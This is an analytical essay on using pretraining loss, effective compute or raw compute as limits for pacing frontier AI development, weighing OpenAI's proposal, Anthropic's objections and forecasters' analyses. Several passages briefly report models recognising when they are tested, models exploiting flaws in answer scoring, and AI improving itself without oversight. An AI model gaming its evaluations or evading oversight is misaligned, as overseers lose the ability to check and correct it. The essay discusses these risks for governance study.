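Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. They want an initial filter to use a metric that regulators can measure easily and early. A developer can calculate raw compute from the number of parameters and tokens, but to calculate effective compute, someone also has to specify the reference recipe and the test, then train enough small models to fit a curve.

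Companies have little reason to share such data, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. Even access to the data would leave some questions unresolved. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it.

Post-training compute is also difficult to include. Heim and Koessler pointed out in 2024 that scaling laws described performance as a function of pretraining compute, so there was no empirical basis for adding compute from later stages to the same total. Researchers have since fitted curves to reinforcement learning, but these still give no general rate for converting its FLOP into effective pretraining FLOP.

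A regulator could use effective compute only to update the threshold, which would avoid having to measure it for each model. At each review, the regulator would estimate the factor by which the field's training methods had improved since the last one and divide the FLOP limit by it. Developers would still report raw compute. This is more practical than measuring each model, but it would treat a company with secret methods the same as one that uses published methods, and estimates of yearly progress differ widely. Heim and Koessler themselves say that other metrics become more relevant as compute becomes a worse proxy for risk. Kaplan's disclosure that several frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP strengthens the case for using other metrics.

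### Common limits based on loss

For a given reference curve, each loss corresponds to one amount of effective pretraining compute. A limit on loss is therefore a limit on effective pretraining compute in different units, and it can be set without choosing an old recipe. OpenAI had already used losses to plan GPT-4, but making loss a shared standard for the industry was a new idea.

Pachocki argues that most AI methods rely on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because software needs fewer bits to store text that a model predicts well. A measure of how well models compress text should therefore track general intelligence, even if AI does much of the research behind the next model.

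OpenAI held a fixed sample of code from its own codebase out of training and measured its models on it. This was necessary because a model that had memorized the code could predict it well without being generally capable. The published results cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and give log-perplexity, which is the same as loss.

GPT-4o's log-perplexity of 0.904 means that it gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 40%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.70, or an average probability of about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the key passage. It also predicts that current methods of auditing models will become less reliable and that models will more often recognize when they are being tested.

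Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a successor to the current practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before answering. Further limits would follow, and the limits would be an industry standard. OpenAI staff said after the post that this was not yet a specific proposal.

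### Four difficulties with the measure

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) recounts four difficulties that Pachocki names: comparing companies, connecting loss to evaluations that people can act on, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and dealing with an unknown floor.

Losses are hard to compare across companies partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a loss of 0.225 per character. If one averages 4 characters per token, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other averages 3, its loss per token is 0.675, which would put it past the window that worries Pachocki. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would bind Anthropic sooner. Dividing the total loss by characters instead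 of tokens removes this bias. The companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could provide fairly easily.

An evaluator also can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether to test for hacking, biology or deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Without such predictions, any particular limit is hard to justify in advance. A developer could still treat reaching a limit as a reason to stop and run a wide range of tests.

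Progress outside pretraining is a more serious problem. Ivanov estimated the rate of this progress from 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. After adjusting loss for differences between tokenizers, Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. If the same held at the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

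Pretraining loss has a floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have. A drop in loss from 0.904 to 0.69 would remove 53% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.50, but 84% if it were 0.65. Equal drops in loss therefore need not be equally difficult or bring equal gains in capability, and nobody knows how much room for improvement is left.

### The acceleration in OpenAI's losses

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint in February 2026, to OpenAI's model losses by release date. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model shown on the chart.

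Moving from GPT-4o's loss to 0.69 would take almost ten years at the earlier rate but about 16 months at the later rate. A regulator who had set a limit in 2025 by extending the earlier trend would have expected to have years to prepare.

However, the later trend covers less than a year, and two joined lines can fit 13 points fairly easily. The fit shows that losses began to fall much faster, but not why or whether this will continue.

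gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then fixed the problem. A model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of accumulated research, and OpenAI could then use spare computing power to scale up further. gw considers this the hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR's report for omitting it.

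The data fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, despite being released almost three years apart, and that GPT-5.5 scored similarly to GPT-4.5. Part of the improvement in 2026 therefore brought OpenAI back to a loss it had already reached with a larger model. If a backlog is the main cause of the acceleration, losses should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up.

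If AI assistance is the main cause, the fast decline could continue. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. The explanations are also compatible, since AI could have helped OpenAI work through its backlog.

Some of the change may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges it has little held-out data. Newer models may also predict code better because developers train them on more of it. Ivanov found that open-weight models' losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection were strongly correlated, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI.

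OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the curve corrects for this. The change came long before the breakpoint, so it can't have caused the recent fall, but it could have hidden earlier progress. At 0.022 a year, the curve fell only about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026. If the new tokenizer hid another 0.03, the earlier rate would be about 0.031 a year and the acceleration would be fivefold instead of sevenfold.

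The most useful missing data are the models' training FLOP. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. Suppose a new model has a loss of 0.80 and its predecessor had 0.88. If the new model used 20 times the compute, scale could explain most of the improvement. If it used the same amount, the recipe must have improved, and other developers could eventually reach a loss of 0.80 without crossing a higher compute threshold. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's chart which of these happened. The dates of the training runs would also help test gw's explanation, because release dates can lag behind the research by months.

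### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal for shared measures, published Anthropic's own losses and offered to collaborate. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit: loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, developers can game it, and the limit would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

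Pachocki concedes that loss doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and proposes using it alongside other measurements. A limit on loss should still restrain later stages to some extent, because in the experiments described earlier, models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. However, Ivanov's estimate suggests that plenty of progress would continue.

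In principle, a developer could easily game a limit on pretraining loss. For example, it could train a capable model never to use the letter Z, which would give the model infinite perplexity on any text containing one. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice a trick this crude but worry about subtler ones, such as unusual tokenizers or training objectives other than predicting the next token. They propose that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little more to recover any ability to predict text that the developer has suppressed. Davidmanheim thinks a base model's perplexity is harder to game than most plausible metrics, except through deliberate sabotage on a particular data set. Gaming seems manageable with competent auditors, but guarding against it makes the measure more complicated than a single number.

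The objection that a limit would encourage more reinforcement learning is harder to answer. Lorica notes that this kind of training has its own alignment challenges. Models can learn to exploit flaws in the way software scores their answers, so a limit meant to allow more time for safety work could encourage a riskier form of training. A separate limit on reinforcement learning compute would help, and a threshold on total FLOP already counts most of that compute. The objection is therefore strong against a limit on loss alone, but much weaker against a limit on loss combined with either of these.

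Anthropic has also proposed measuring companies instead of models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. These figures are more relevant than loss to the danger that worries Kaplan most, AI that improves itself without human oversight, but they don't define a limit on a model's capabilities.

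### A useful limit, but not the best one

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, analysed a simple version of the proposal in which companies agree that, for at least a few months, they will not train models with lower perplexity. Larsen and colleagues conclude that it would be good, "but less good than other pacing proposals".

Besides gaming, Larsen and colleagues worry about an overhang, a stock of better algorithms that companies discover but can't fully use under the limit. Suppose the limit holds loss fixed for a year while algorithms improve threefold and available compute grows fourfold. A developer's first run after the limit ends could use 12 times as much effective compute as its last run under the limit. Another company could also steal the algorithms and use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues would be much more favourable to a version that also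 limited the build-up of unused algorithmic progress.

They think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman makes similar objections in a reply to Davidmanheim and prefers caps on compute or a mandatory delay before companies use new models.

Larsen and colleagues give good answers to their own objections. Almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. If companies move compute away from research, for example, they can later move it back. Slowing AI does more harm than good only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Pachocki's successive limits could also release the overhang gradually. If the next loss limit were only 0.02 lower, a company could not use its whole stock of new algorithms in one pretraining run, however efficient they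 were. A cap on the run's FLOP would not prevent that.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to post-training, which a company could keep using to improve its models throughout. The case for limiting loss is therefore strongest when the limit is added to measures that restrain a company's research as a whole. Larsen and colleagues think the benefit of establishing any real standard would probably outweigh the risk that it crowds out better ones.

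### Comparing the measures

The table applies the four tests for an anchor to raw compute, effective compute, pretraining loss and capability indices.

| Measure | Can a developer predict it before training? | Does it predict capability? | Does the relation last? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | Yes, from planned parameters and tokens | Roughly, for similar recipes | No, better recipes keep lowering the compute needed | Usually, with model details or chip records |
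| Effective compute | Yes, if small runs reveal the new recipe's efficiency | Better than raw compute, but poorly for new kinds of post-training | Longer than for raw compute, if someone keeps updating the estimates | Only with the recipes and results of small runs |
| Pretraining loss | Often to within 1 or 2% for a known recipe | Well for models with similar post-training | Only partly, because post-training improves | Yes, with access to the base model and private test text |
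| Capability index | Less reliably than loss | Most directly, for skills the benchmarks cover | Until benchmarks become too easy or developers train for them | Yes, once the model is available |

A capabilities index comes closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know, but its scores are imprecise and available late. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The frontier has recently advanced by 16.6 points a year, so that interval spans about five months of progress.

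Loss is much cheaper to check than effective compute. Testing a model the size of the largest Llama 3 on 10 million tokens takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, or under six hours on one H100 at the speed Meta achieved in training. Renting the chip for that long costs less than $20. An auditor would need the base model, before post-training, and would have to keep the test text secret so that developers could not train on it.

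These differences suggest using loss to correct a compute threshold before using it to replace one. Developers could report their planned FLOP before training, as European law already requires above 10^25, and an auditor could measure the base model's loss afterwards. The regulator could then track how much compute models need to reach the same loss, and so learn how quickly improvements in pretraining were making the threshold outdated. It would still need capability tests to detect improvements from post-training.
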